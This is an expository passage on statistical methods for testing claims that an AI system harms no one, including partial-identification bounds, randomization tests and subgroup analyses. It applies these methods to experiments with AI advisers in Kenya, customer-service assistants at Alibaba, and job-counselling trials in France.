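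They are much less useful for proving that there is no harm. The gap between the lower and upper bounds within a group is the smallest of *m*₀, 1 − *m*₀, *m*₁ and 1 − *m*₁, which is 10% for both groups of callers. It is zero only if one of the success rates is 0 or 100%. Kallus proves more generally that data determine the fraction harmed exactly only when, within every group that the measured characteristics can distinguish, the outcome under one of the two options is certain.

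Such certainty exists in some cases. If a disease always kills untreated patients, treatment cannot be the reason a treated patient died. If a machine part never fails under the old software, every failure under the new software is a harm. But an analyst can rarely be certain whether a person will find a job, recover from an infection or renew a subscription, however much they know about that person. In one of Kallus's simulations, the range narrows from between zero and 50% to exactly 25% as seven characteristics become better predictors of the outcome, but real characteristics seldom predict that well.

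Even if only groups that gain on average get the AI, some of their members could be harmed. If the advice line kept human staff for inexperienced callers and used the AI for experienced ones, it would solve 60% of all problems instead of 50%. But up to 10% of the experienced callers, or 5% of all callers, could still be worse off than with human staff. Kallus shows that when each group gets the option with the better average, it is always possible that no one would have done better with the other option, and almost always possible that someone would have.

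### Job counseling in France

Kallus applied the method to a real experiment, reported in *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014). The experiment compared the French employment agency's standard services with two intensive counseling programs, one run by a public agency and one by private firms. It included 44,000 job seekers at about 216 public employment agencies, according to *Accompagnement des demandeurs d'emploi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in such trials. Behaghel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the effects of offering the two programs. But more people enrolled in the private program, which implied that the public one had about twice the effect on each participant.

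Kallus then supposed that a government offering the private program wanted to switch to the public one, perhaps to save money. The switch would raise the share of participants who have a job within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points, a relative increase of 4.9%, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8 points. A policymaker might well regard the switch as harmless.

These figures imply that about 25% of the people offered the private program found work in time. Without further information, the fraction harmed by the switch could be anywhere from zero to about 25%. Kallus added what the researchers knew about each person beforehand, including age, education, work experience, region, number of children and reason for unemployment. The upper bound stayed above 20%, but the lower bound rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found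 work under the private program would therefore not find it under the public one. The same was true of a switch from the standard services to either intensive program, so the extra help must have left some people without a job they would otherwise have had.

A computer that searches through many characteristics will always find groups that seem to lose, some of them by chance. Kallus's method guards against this by learning the groups from one part of the sample and measuring their outcomes in another. If it learns the wrong groups, they mix people who lose with people who gain, so the estimated lower bound on harm tends to be too low. The finding that the switch harms somebody can therefore hold even if the machine learning is inaccurate.

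A companion paper, *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022), reports with 90% confidence that the same experiment contains a group of about 56% of the job seekers for whom the average effect of the switch is negative. The switch can harm at most about 25% of job seekers, however, because only about that share found work under the private program and it could not harm anyone who would not have. For most members of the group, then, the switch must make no difference or even help. The confidence level also applies to each group size separately, so it is somewhat optimistic for a size singled out because its result stands out among a hundred.

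The result also depended on what the researchers had recorded. Kallus detected no significant risk when the analysis used only age and whether a person had dropped out of high school, was of African origin or lived in the Paris region. A developer who collects little information about users may therefore miss harm that the same experiment would have revealed with more information about each user.

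### Outcomes with many values

Incomes and test scores take many values, so an experiment gives two whole distributions instead of two success rates. Sometimes these are enough to calculate the exact fraction of people harmed. Suppose somebody shuffled the two columns of incomes for Ana, Ben, Carla, David and Esther separately, so that nobody could tell which income with the AI belonged to whom. Without the AI, all five people earn between $4,000 and $7,000. With it, four earn at least $7,500 and one earns $1,000. However the columns match up, four people gained and one lost, so the fraction harmed is one in five. The shuffled columns would not show that the person harmed was Esther.

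In other cases, the whole distribution can improve even though some people are harmed. Suppose that five people earn $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 without an AI system, and that the five incomes are $2,000, $3,000, $4,000, $5,000 and $6,000 with it. The income at every rank is $1,000 higher. Everyone may have gained $1,000, or the three highest earners may each have lost $1,000 while the two lowest earners rose to $5,000 and $6,000. In the second case, the system harmed three of the five people.

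The general rule uses an arbitrary income level *y*. If 30% of people earn less than *y* with the AI, and only 20% earn *y* or less without it, at least 10% must have dropped from above *y* to below it. The lower bound on the fraction harmed is the largest such excess at any income level:

max over *y* of [P(*Y*(1) < *y*) − P(*Y*(0) ≤ *y*)], or zero if no level has an excess.

The upper bound comes from the opposite comparison, because people who went from *y* or less to *y* or more cannot have lost. It is 1 minus the largest value of P(*Y*(0) ≤ *y*) − P(*Y*(1) < *y*). The two bounds are called Makarov bounds. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to separate harm that a treatment causes directly from harm that runs through an intermediate step. For example, a diagnostic tool might harm one patient through bad advice and another by leading the clinician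 to cut the examination short.

Economists often compare the two distributions position by position, such as the poorest tenth with a program and the poorest tenth without it. Kaji and Cao (2025) warn in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* that these differences are effects on individuals only if everyone keeps their place in the ranking. This assumption, called rank invariance, would rule out the second story about the five incomes.

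The comparison is still useful without the assumption. Kaji and Cao show that the difference between the two poorest tenths is the lowest possible average effect on the people who would have been poorest without the program. They apply this to an experiment with small loans to poor households, in which many of the average effects were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They find a significant gain in the value of livestock among the households that would have owned the least. This is better evidence about vulnerable people than an overall average, but it is still an average, so some of the poorest households may have lost. They also study a welfare reform in Connecticut, where their bounds imply that the reform led some people to work more and others to work less, even though nobody could observe the same person both with and without the reform.

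### The worst-affected tenth

The fraction harmed counts a loss of one dollar the same as ruin. *Treatment Effect Risk* therefore studies the average effect on the worst-affected share of the population, such as the worst-affected tenth. The measure comes from finance, where analysts call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and use it for the average loss in the worst cases. For outcomes that vary continuously, the CVaR of individual effects at level *α* is

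CVaR_*α* = the mean of *τᵢ* among people with *τᵢ* at or below its *α*-quantile.

Unlike financial losses, individual effects cannot be observed. Kallus illustrates the difficulty with normally distributed outcomes that have a standard deviation of 1 both with and without the treatment. The individual effects then have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth is the overall average effect minus 1.75 times that standard deviation. For an overall average gain of 0.2 standard deviations of the outcome, the formula gives these results.

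| Correlation between the two potential outcomes | Fraction harmed | Average effect on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | +0.20 |
| 0.99 | 8% | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 33% | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 42% | −1.55 |
| 0 | 44% | −2.27 |

An experiment would produce the same data under all five rows. At a correlation of 0.9, people who do well without the AI would nearly always do well with it, but a third of all people would still be worse off with it. The table understates the range because it assumes that the two potential outcomes are jointly normal. Without that assumption, the Makarov bounds imply that up to 92% of people could be harmed, if most people lose very little and the rest gain a lot.

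Group averages set an upper limit on the effect on the worst-affected people. In the table of five incomes, the countryside gained an average of $500 per person and the town gained $2,500, so the effect on the worst-affected fifth can be no better than a $500 gain. That fifth is Esther, who actually lost $6,000. The limit would prove harm only if it were negative, so a positive limit leaves open whether anyone was harmed.

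To show that the worst-affected people are not doing badly, an analyst also needs to know how much individual effects can differ from their group's average. Kallus considers several ways to cap this difference. For example, if nobody's effect is more than $6,500 below the group average, the worst-affected fifth loses no more than $6,000. An experiment does not reveal such a cap, but it does show how much outcomes vary within each group. From that, an analyst can derive a limit by using the worst possible correlation, −1, between people's outcomes with and without the treatment. This limit needs no further assumption, though it may be very pessimistic. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) notes that a treatment may harm many people if the variance of individual effects is large relative to the average effect. An experiment can only put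 bounds on that variance too.

Kallus shows that when outcomes are simply successes or failures, the average effect on the worst-affected share of people follows from the overall average effect and the fraction harmed, so it adds no new information.

### Assuming that the AI never harms

This ambiguity disappears if an analyst assumes that nobody does worse with the AI than without it. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity and write it as *Yᵢ*(1) ≥ *Yᵢ*(0) for every person *i*. The fraction harmed is then zero, and the fraction helped is exactly *m*₁ − *m*₀.

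The assumption can be reasonable in a study of how many people a treatment helps. Using it to support a no-harm claim is circular, because it is the no-harm claim. Data can show that it is false, as they do for the advice line, where the inexperienced callers' success rate falls. But it could still be false even if every group gains on average.

Support for the claim that no one was harmed has to come from knowing how the system works. If a program only alerts people to benefits they have not claimed, it is hard to see how it could make anyone less likely to receive them. The same argument does not apply to the Kenyan tool, because some of its advice was unsafe.

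The opposite simplification is to assume that a person's two potential outcomes are independent. The fraction harmed is then *m*₀(1 − *m*₁), which is 25% in Kallus's A/B test and 2.1% in the Kenyan trial, almost the upper bound. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* calls this assumption almost always unrealistic. For example, a patient with a dangerous infection is more likely than others to do badly both with the AI and without it.

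It is more honest to vary the correlation and report what each value implies. In the Kenyan trial, using the raw rates, a correlation of 0.5 between the two potential outcomes would mean that the tool caused treatment to fail for 1.1% of patients, and a correlation of 0.9 would mean that it did so for 0.3%. Readers can then judge which correlation is plausible, but they cannot determine it from the trial.

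The four types assume that each person has a settled outcome under each option, which may not be true. Suppose instead that every user in the A/B test has a 50% chance of renewing under either version, decided by a separate coin toss for each version. A quarter of users would then renew under A but not under B, although switching to B changed nobody's chances. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) constructs a similar case, in which harm occurs only among patients who are equally likely to recover with and without treatment. It is doubtful that a developer should be held responsible for this kind of bad luck. Nobody was harmed if harm means worsening someone's chances, but a quarter of users were harmed if it means giving them a worse result than they would have had otherwise. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), among other works, objects to the second standard.

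### Adding data on people's own choices

Outside data on what happens when people choose for themselves whether to use the AI can sometimes narrow the bounds on the fraction harmed, without any assumption about correlations. Suppose 50% of users succeed in each group of a randomized experiment, so the fraction harmed could be anything from zero to 50%. When the same kind of users can choose, half choose the AI, and 80% succeed both among those who choose it and among those who don't.

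Users who avoid the AI and succeed make up 40% of all users, and those who choose it and succeed make up another 40%. According to the experiment, only 50% of all users would succeed if everyone had the AI. That 50% includes the 40% who already choose the AI and succeed, so at most 10% of all users avoid the AI but would succeed with it. Therefore, at least 30% of all users succeed without the AI but would fail with it, even though its average effect is zero.

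Data on users' choices can also rule out harm. Suppose again that half the users choose the AI and half avoid it, and that everyone who chooses it succeeds and everyone who avoids it fails. The users who choose it are unharmed because they succeed with it, and the users who avoid it could not be harmed by it because they fail without it, so the fraction harmed must be zero.

Such a calculation requires that the people who chose resemble the people in the experiment, and that choosing does not itself change the outcome, as it might if users try harder with a tool they picked. It also requires records of people who could have used the AI but didn't. For the Kenyan tool, these records could come from clinics where clinicians decide for each patient whether to switch it on.

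## Testing a no-harm claim with a randomized experiment

Bounds on the fraction harmed start from the exact distributions of outcomes with and without the AI. But a real experiment has a limited number of participants, so the AI group can do worse than the control group just because weaker people landed in it. To refute a no-harm claim, one has to show that this explanation is unlikely. In 1935 the statistician Ronald Fisher described a way to test this that relies only on participants having been assigned to the groups at random.

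### Reshuffling the groups

Suppose a teacher randomly picks four of eight students to get an AI tutor. On the exam, the students with the tutor score 48, 55, 58 and 66, and those without it score 62, 71, 75 and 80. The tutored students average 56.75, which is 15.25 points below the others' average of 72.

Suppose the tutor affected no one. Each student would then have had the same score in either group, so we know what the teacher would have seen under any other draw. There are 70 ways to pick four students out of eight. Only two of them give the tutored group an average of 56.75 or lower. One is the actual draw, and the other replaces the student who scored 66 with the student who scored 62. So if the tutor affected no one, the probability of a shortfall at least this large was 2/70, or 2.9%. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally reject a hypothesis when the p-value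 is 5% or less.

The reshuffling has to follow the same procedure as the original random assignment. For the Kenyan trial, that means reassigning the 103 clinicians and keeping all of each clinician's patients with them.

### From no effect to no harm

Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) prove in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* that the p-value for the hypothesis that a treatment affected nobody is also valid for the hypothesis that it harmed nobody. This holds even if the treatment helped some people a lot and others not at all. They call the no-harm hypothesis a bounded null hypothesis, because it limits each individual effect on one side without specifying its size. They argue that the test therefore establishes more than was assumed by critics, who called the no-effect hypothesis "uninteresting and academic" because hardly anyone believed it. A researcher who tests at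 the 5% level will wrongly reject a true no-harm claim at most 5% of the time. At that risk of error, the eight exam scores refute the claim that the tutor harmed nobody, and therefore also the claim that the tutor was a Pareto improvement.

To see why this works, suppose that the tutor harmed no one and raised one student's score from 60 to 66. Without it, the eight students would have scored 48, 55, 58, 60, 62, 71, 75 and 80. The lottery would then have picked the four weakest students, an outcome with a probability of 1/70, or 1.4%. The test gives a higher probability, 2.9%, so it errs in favor of the no-harm claim.

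The test errs on that side whatever the gains are. In the actual draw, every student whose score includes a gain is in the tutored group, so the gains raise that group's average as much as they can. In a reshuffled draw, some of these students land in the other group and raise its average instead. Gains therefore make the actual draw look better relative to the reshuffled ones, which can only raise the p-value.

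The same argument in symbols uses *D*(*a*, *y*) for the tutored group's average minus the other group's, given a draw *a* and a list of scores *y*. Let *z* be the actual draw, *Y* the observed scores and *Y*(0) the scores without the tutor. If no one was harmed, then for every draw *a*

*D*(*a*, *Y*) − *D*(*a*, *Y*(0)) ≤ *D*(*z*, *Y*) − *D*(*z*, *Y*(0)).

So any draw that looks at least as bad as the actual one in the scores *Y*(0) also looks at least as bad in the observed scores. The test counts all of these draws and perhaps others, so its p-value is at least as large as the p-value from *Y*(0), which is valid because those scores do not depend on the lottery.

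The 16 units from the table with question marks show the same pattern. If their outcomes are pain scores, the treated units' higher average suggests harm. Caughey and colleagues calculate a p-value of 4.0% if the treatment affected nobody, 2.7% if it relieved two units' pain and left the others alone, and 0.2% if it relieved everyone's pain by one point. "No effect on anybody" is the version of the no-harm claim that is hardest to reject, so rejecting it means rejecting the others too.

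The proof covers only some ways of comparing two groups. It covers the difference in averages and many comparisons based on ranks, but not the *t* statistic, which divides the difference in averages by its standard error. A big rise in one treated person's outcome can increase the standard error so much that the *t* statistic falls, even though the difference in averages has grown.

As Caughey and colleagues point out, compensating the losers would still require a fairly precise estimate of each person's gain or loss, which the test does not provide.

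### The worst harm and the number harmed

The test can also show how large the harm was. To test the hypothesis that the tutor lowered nobody's score by more than 4 points, we add 4 points to each tutored student's score and reshuffle as before. Three of the 70 draws (4.3%) are now at least as bad as the actual one, so we can reject the hypothesis and conclude with 95% confidence that at least one student lost more than 4 points. If we add 5 points, five draws (7.1%) are at least as bad, and we can no longer reject. Repeating a test for different values is called inverting it, and it gives a lower confidence limit for the largest individual harm.

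To find out whether the tutor harmed more than one student, we test the hypothesis that it harmed at most one. The worst case for the test is that this was the student with 48, who would have come top of all eight without the tutor. With that student moved to the top, the tutored students hold ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8, which add up to 15. Of the 70 possible draws, 17 (24%) give a sum of 15 or less, so we cannot reject the hypothesis. The exam establishes that the tutor harmed at least one student, but not that it harmed two.

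Larger samples establish more. Caughey and colleagues reanalyzed a 1996 study of shoe workers exposed to benzene, in which the outcome was the percentage of a person's cells with damaged chromosomes. They matched 20 exposed workers with 20 unexposed people from the same area on age, alcohol and smoking. For one type of damage, gaps in the chromosomes, they conclude with 90% confidence that:

- the largest individual effect was at least 14.2 percentage points;
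- benzene harms at least 15 of the 40 people;
- it harms at least 9 of the 40 by 5 percentage points or more.

These limits hold jointly, so they need no correction for making several statements. The minimum was 6 people for breaks, another type of damage, and 2 for rearrangements.

The 40 people include the 20 who were never exposed, so some of the harm is what those 20 would have suffered if exposed. The analysis also assumes that, after matching, exposure was as good as random, although no lottery decided who worked with benzene. Its result would be misleading if the shoe workers differed from their neighbors in some other way that damages chromosomes.

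The true number of victims may be well above the minimum of 15. With 20 people exposed, the method could not establish more than 20 victims even if benzene harmed all 40, because it allows for the possibility that everyone with a large effect was in the exposed group. *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (Chen and Li, 2024) calls this overly conservative, since a lottery rarely produces such a split. It gets tighter limits by drawing conclusions about the exposed and unexposed people separately and then combining them.

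### When many gain and a few lose

The benzene study was an easy case because the exposed workers did much worse on average. AI developers usually make no-harm claims about products that help on average, and the same test can be nearly useless for checking those claims.

Suppose 1,000 people take part in an experiment and half of them get an AI tool. The tool improves outcomes for 98% of its users by a tenth of a standard deviation and worsens them for the other 2% by two standard deviations, a serious loss. The average effect is still a small gain. A test that looks for a lower average in the AI group has about a 0.5% chance of rejecting the no-harm claim at the 5% level, compared with 5% if the tool had no effect on anyone. A developer's report that such a test "found no evidence of harm" is therefore very weak evidence that the tool harms no one.

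In the Kenyan trial, chance alone would produce a gap in raw failure rates as large as the observed one about 30% of the time, even if the patients had been independent. Only the excess of failures over the control group counts as evidence of harm, so rejecting the no-harm claim would have taken roughly 118 failures in the AI group instead of 102.

When outcomes take many values, it helps to look at the extremes, for example with the Stephenson rank sum. This method considers every possible subset of, say, ten participants and counts how often the worst result in the subset is from the AI group. If half the participants have the AI and it affects no one, this should happen about half the time. A few badly harmed users will raise the count because they are often the worst of their ten, while modest gains among the others matter much less. With subsets of two, the method is practically the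 Wilcoxon rank sum, a standard test that mostly reflects typical effects.

Caughey and colleagues compared these tests in simulations with 120 participants. When the average effect was zero or in the opposite direction, the difference in averages and the Wilcoxon test had almost no power to detect people with extreme effects. The Stephenson test could detect them, and more easily with larger subsets. However, very large subsets worked poorly when a single participant had an extreme outcome unrelated to the treatment. Caughey and colleagues suggest subsets of ten. The Stephenson test doesn't help in a case like the Kenyan one, because a success-or-failure outcome has no extreme values to weight.

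With the right comparison, a test can detect people whom a treatment moved in the opposite direction from the average, even when the average effect is strong. Caughey and colleagues used data on 104,000 schoolchildren, treating month of birth as random. Children born in January started school 0.7 years older, on average, than children born in December. But about 15% of the December children waited a year and then started at an older age than January children who started on time, so December children were more common among those who started after age 7.67. If a January birthday never made a child start younger, this pattern could arise only by chance, with a probability below 10⁻¹⁶. If starting at an older age were a benefit, a January birthday would therefore be a large gain on average but still harm some children.

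Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) warn in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* that trying several comparisons and reporting the most favorable one makes false rejections much more likely than the stated 5%. A developer could instead pick a comparison that is unlikely to find harm. Kim and colleagues propose a test that combines several rank statistics and stays valid. In an experiment with a teacher training program, it suggested that about half of the trained teachers had benefited, whereas a test using only one of the statistics could suggest that only a small minority had. I would want developers to commit to such a combined test before they see the data.

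Even a better test can extract only limited information from the data. In *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, Du and Li (2026) use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative outcome distributions. They prove that, as the sample grows, their confidence limits become at least as good as the best bounds that can be derived from the two distributions. Those bounds can still include zero harm when many people have lost, as with the five incomes that rose at every rank.

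### How rare and how small a detectable harm can be

Suppose a million people use an AI system that has no effect on nearly all of them, and investigators know exactly how outcomes would be distributed without it. These conditions are far better than those of any real experiment, but the investigators still might not be able to tell that the system harmed a few people, because some people do badly without being harmed by it.

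Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study this kind of problem. Each of *n* people has a score, which we can take to measure how badly they are doing. The scores of unharmed people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A small number of people, *n*^(1−*β*), have been harmed, and the harm shifts each of their scores by the same amount, √(2*r* ln *n*). A larger *β* means fewer victims and a larger *r* means worse harm. As *n* grows, reliable detection is possible if *r* is above the following boundary and impossible by any method if *r* is below it:

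*β* − 1/2, if 1/2 < *β* ≤ 3/4;

(1 − √(1 − *β*))², if 3/4 < *β* < 1.

*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits the boundary to Yuri Ingster and, independently, to Jin. For a million people and *β* = 3/4, there are about 32 victims and the boundary is *r* = 1/4, a shift of √(0.5 × 13.8), or 2.6, standard deviations. On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15 points, each victim would have to lose more than 39 points for the harm to be detectable.

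| People harmed among 1,000,000 | Shift that each must exceed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 |

As the number of victims falls toward one, the required shift approaches 5.3 standard deviations, because a single victim's outcome must be distinguishable from the worst outcome that chance produces among a million unharmed people.

An average is hopeless for this purpose. Shifting 32 people by 2.6 standard deviations adds about 83 to the sum of all the scores, but the sum of a million independent scores varies by about 1,000 through chance alone. It is better to count how many people have very bad scores and compare the count with what chance would produce. Donoho and Jin do this with a statistic called higher criticism, after a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that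 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels and takes the largest excess:

max over *α* of √*n* (share significant at level *α* − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*)).

In theory, looking only at the worst score works as well as higher criticism if at most 32 people in a million are harmed. If 500 are harmed, it detects only shifts above 1.7 standard deviations, while higher criticism detects shifts above 1.2.

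The boundary describes what can be detected as the population grows without limit, and in a population of a million the harm has to be well above it to be detected. Chance alone puts three or four unharmed people in a million beyond 4.5 standard deviations. If the harm shifts its victims by 2.6 standard deviations, only about one of the 32 also passes that threshold, which nobody would notice. If the shift is 4, about ten do, and the excess is easy to notice. Even then, investigators would know that the system had harmed somebody but not which of the 13 or so people were its victims. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, stress that detecting whether any effects exist is a more modest goal than identifying them, and often the only realistic one.

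Real data would rarely meet the calculation's assumptions. It assumes that people's scores are independent, but users at the same clinic or employer tend to do well or badly together. It also assumes a known normal distribution. Outcomes such as income or medical costs produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does, and investigators would normally have to estimate the distribution from a control group. Donoho and Jin describe adjustments for correlated scores and for unknown distributions, though these require additional information, such as a good estimate of the correlations.

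The most generous assumption may be that the system leaves everyone else unchanged. A useful AI system prevents very bad outcomes for some people. If it does so for 32 people but causes very bad outcomes for 32 others, the number of very bad scores stays the same, so counting them won't reveal the harm.

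## Finding groups that lose when the average gains

Dividing people into groups can sometimes reveal harm that doesn't show in the total. Suppose an AI system causes very bad outcomes, mostly among people over 70, and prevents equally many, mostly among younger people. The total stays the same, but the count rises in the older group and falls in the younger one.

The average effect among people who share stated characteristics is called a subgroup effect. For a group *g*, it is

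*τ_g* = the mean of *τᵢ* over the people *i* in *g*.

The average effect is the mean of the subgroup effects, each weighted by the group's share of the population. An average near zero can therefore come from a system that has little effect on anyone, or from one whose gains in some groups offset its losses in others. A randomized experiment can distinguish these cases if the researchers recorded the characteristic that the effect depends on, because access to the AI was also random within each group. A negative effect in any subgroup refutes the no-harm claim, as it did with the inexperienced callers to the advice line.

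### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses. The researchers randomly gave 322 owners an AI business adviser, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered each question over WhatsApp with three to five pieces of advice. The other 318 got standard business guides. All the owners reported revenues and profits in three surveys before the experiment and up to four afterwards, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

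The AI adviser made no detectable difference on average. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But businesses that started below the median lost 0.09 standard deviations (−0.15 to −0.03), while those above it gained 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38). Each group is half the sample, so the two effects average to 0.05. The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a possible gain of over 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the interval for the gain includes zero.

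The spread of profits also gave weak evidence that the adviser affected businesses unequally. After the experiment began, average monthly profits were about 26,000 Kenyan shillings in both groups, but Otis and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 34,100 with the adviser and 27,900 without it. If the adviser had changed everyone's profits by the same amount, the standard deviations would differ only by chance. The evidence is weak because a few unusually profitable businesses could produce such a gap.

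The reason the weaker businesses lost is less certain. In the 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues suggested that the owners of these businesses had asked about harder problems. The published version attributes the difference to which advice owners chose to follow. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, weaker performers more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, while stronger performers more often found something that suited their business, such as backup power for blackouts.

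### Customer service at Alibaba

An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found losses at the other end of the scale. Alibaba's customer-service agents answer people by text chat, often several at once. In early 2024, the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new agents an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that over four weeks, the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by about 8% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It did not detectably change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. The researchers then divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment.

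| Agents by earlier rating | Share of chats in which they used the AI's suggestions | Effect of access on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.28 |

Among agents in the highest fifth, the share of ratings that expressed dissatisfaction rose by 7 percentage points, and the rate at which customers came back with the same problem rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted these agents' routines for handling several chats at once. Using it led them to spend longer in other chats and reply more slowly late in a conversation.

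Grouping agents by past ratings could produce part of this pattern on its own. Before the experiment, agents had an average of about 37 rated chats each, and individual ratings vary so much that some agents must have reached the top fifth partly by luck. Their ratings would have fallen even without AI, through regression to the mean. By a rough calculation, this would lower the top fifth's average by about 0.15 points. Among top agents with the assistant, the average rating fell by 0.16, from 4.01 to 3.85.

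Comparing top agents who got the assistant with top agents who did not would solve the problem, because luck would fade equally in both groups. But the regression that Ni and colleagues describe adjusts for daily changes common to all agents, and apparently does not adjust separately for each fifth. The rise in repeat contacts is less likely to reflect fading luck, because repeat contacts were not used to form the groups, but it is one of 25 estimates and significant only at the 5% level. Harm to service among the best agents is therefore plausible but not established. The Kenyan result is more secure on this point, because it compares weaker businesses that had the adviser with weaker ones that didn't.

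If both findings hold, the weakest performers lost in one experiment and the strongest in the other, so nobody could safely have assumed in advance which group would lose. Otis and colleagues cite four earlier experiments in which AI helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. A developer who relied on those experiments would have expected the weaker Kenyan businesses to gain the most.

Dang and Nguyen (2026) propose in *Verified, not generated* that the pattern depends on who has to tell good AI output from bad. They studied a British university course in which a tutor checked AI-generated study materials before students saw them. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the lowest fifth of marks, though the study compared students from two different years without randomizing them. The Kenyan owners had to judge the advice themselves, which is probably harder for people whose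 businesses are already struggling. This theory fits both cases but would not have predicted losses among Alibaba's best agents, who used the suggestions sparingly.

### Choosing groups in advance

Researchers can guard against misleading findings by naming the groups they will compare before they see the results. Otis and colleagues registered three comparisons: by earlier business performance, by gender, and by whether owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week. They found a difference only by earlier performance. That difference would be much weaker evidence if they had tried fifty characteristics afterwards and reported the most striking one.

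The groups also have to be defined by characteristics that the AI cannot have changed. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, randomly gave 212 of 318 university students access to GPT while they studied. All the students then took an exam without it. Those who had copied GPT's answers or ignored it did no better than the control group, and in some cases worse, while those who had questioned or corrected it did better.

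The students who copied may have been weaker students who would have done badly anyway, so we can't conclude that AI access harmed them. The fair comparison is with students in the control group who would have copied if they'd had the chance, but nobody can pick them out. A comparison by prior knowledge, which the researchers measured beforehand, avoids this problem.

Subgroup effects can differ without anyone losing, for instance if one group gains a lot and another a little. In 1985, the statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for the more serious case, in which some groups gain and others lose:

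1. Estimate the effect *D* in each group, and its standard error *s*.
2. Add up *D*²/*s*² over the groups that seem to gain, and separately over the groups that seem to lose.
3. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value, which at the 5% level is 2.71 for two groups and 6.50 for five.

The smaller sum is large only if there is strong evidence of both gains and losses. For the Kenyan experiment, the reported p-values imply a sum of about 7.3 for the loss and 3.3 for the gain. Since 3.3 exceeds the threshold of 2.71, the test rejects the hypothesis that no group gains while another loses, with a p-value of about 3.5%. It would also reject this hypothesis for the Alibaba estimates, but the test accounts only for chance and does not correct for regression to the mean.

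Refuting a no-harm claim does not require this test, because one group's loss is enough.

### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

The people who lose may share a combination of characteristics that nobody thought to register, such as being new to a job and working nights. A causal forest, a method that Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed, searches for such combinations:

1. Draw a random part of the participants and divide it in two.
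2. In one half, try many ways of splitting people by a characteristic, such as age above or below 40. Keep the split that makes the effects on the two sides differ most, and continue splitting each side until the groups are small.
3. In the other half, estimate the effect in each small group by comparing its members with and without the AI.
4. Repeat this with thousands of random parts, and combine the results into a predicted effect for each combination of characteristics.

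Steps 2 and 3 use different people, as in Kallus's search for losing groups, so that chance differences in one half don't carry over to the other.

The forest predicts the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics, which may differ a lot from the effect on any one person. The predictions are also noisy, so the lowest of thousands will often be negative even if the AI harms nobody.

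A more reliable approach uses the predictions only to sort people. Researchers train the forest, or any other model, on half the participants and use it to predict effects for the other half. They sort the second half into fifths, from the lowest predicted effect to the highest, and within each fifth compare people who had the AI with people who didn't. If the lowest fifth does worse with the AI by more than chance can explain, the AI has harmed somebody. Like Kallus's search, this test remains valid even if the model is poor. Because the result can depend on how the participants were split, researchers usually repeat the procedure with many splits and combine the results.

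A poor model makes harm harder to find. A useless one sorts people at random, so each fifth shows roughly the overall average effect. If all five fifths gain, either no group loses or the model failed to find one that does. The method also needs many participants. In an experiment with 10,000 people, 5,000 remain for the final comparison, with 1,000 in each fifth, half of whom use the AI. The researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss in the lowest fifth only if it averaged at least 0.18 standard deviations.

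### Large samples and false alarms

Comparing groups takes far more people than estimating an average. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of *σ*, and half of *N* participants get the AI. The standard error of the average effect is 2*σ*/√*N*. If the participants divide into two equal groups, the standard error of each subgroup effect is 2*σ*/√(*N*/2), and the standard error of the difference between the two effects is

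√2 × 2*σ*/√(*N*/2) = 4*σ*/√*N*.

When a sample is split into two equal subgroups, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the average effect, so estimating the difference equally well takes four times as many people. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. If it is half the size of the average effect, the estimate has to be twice as precise again, which raises the required sample to 16 times the original. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only about an 11% chance of detecting an interaction half that size.

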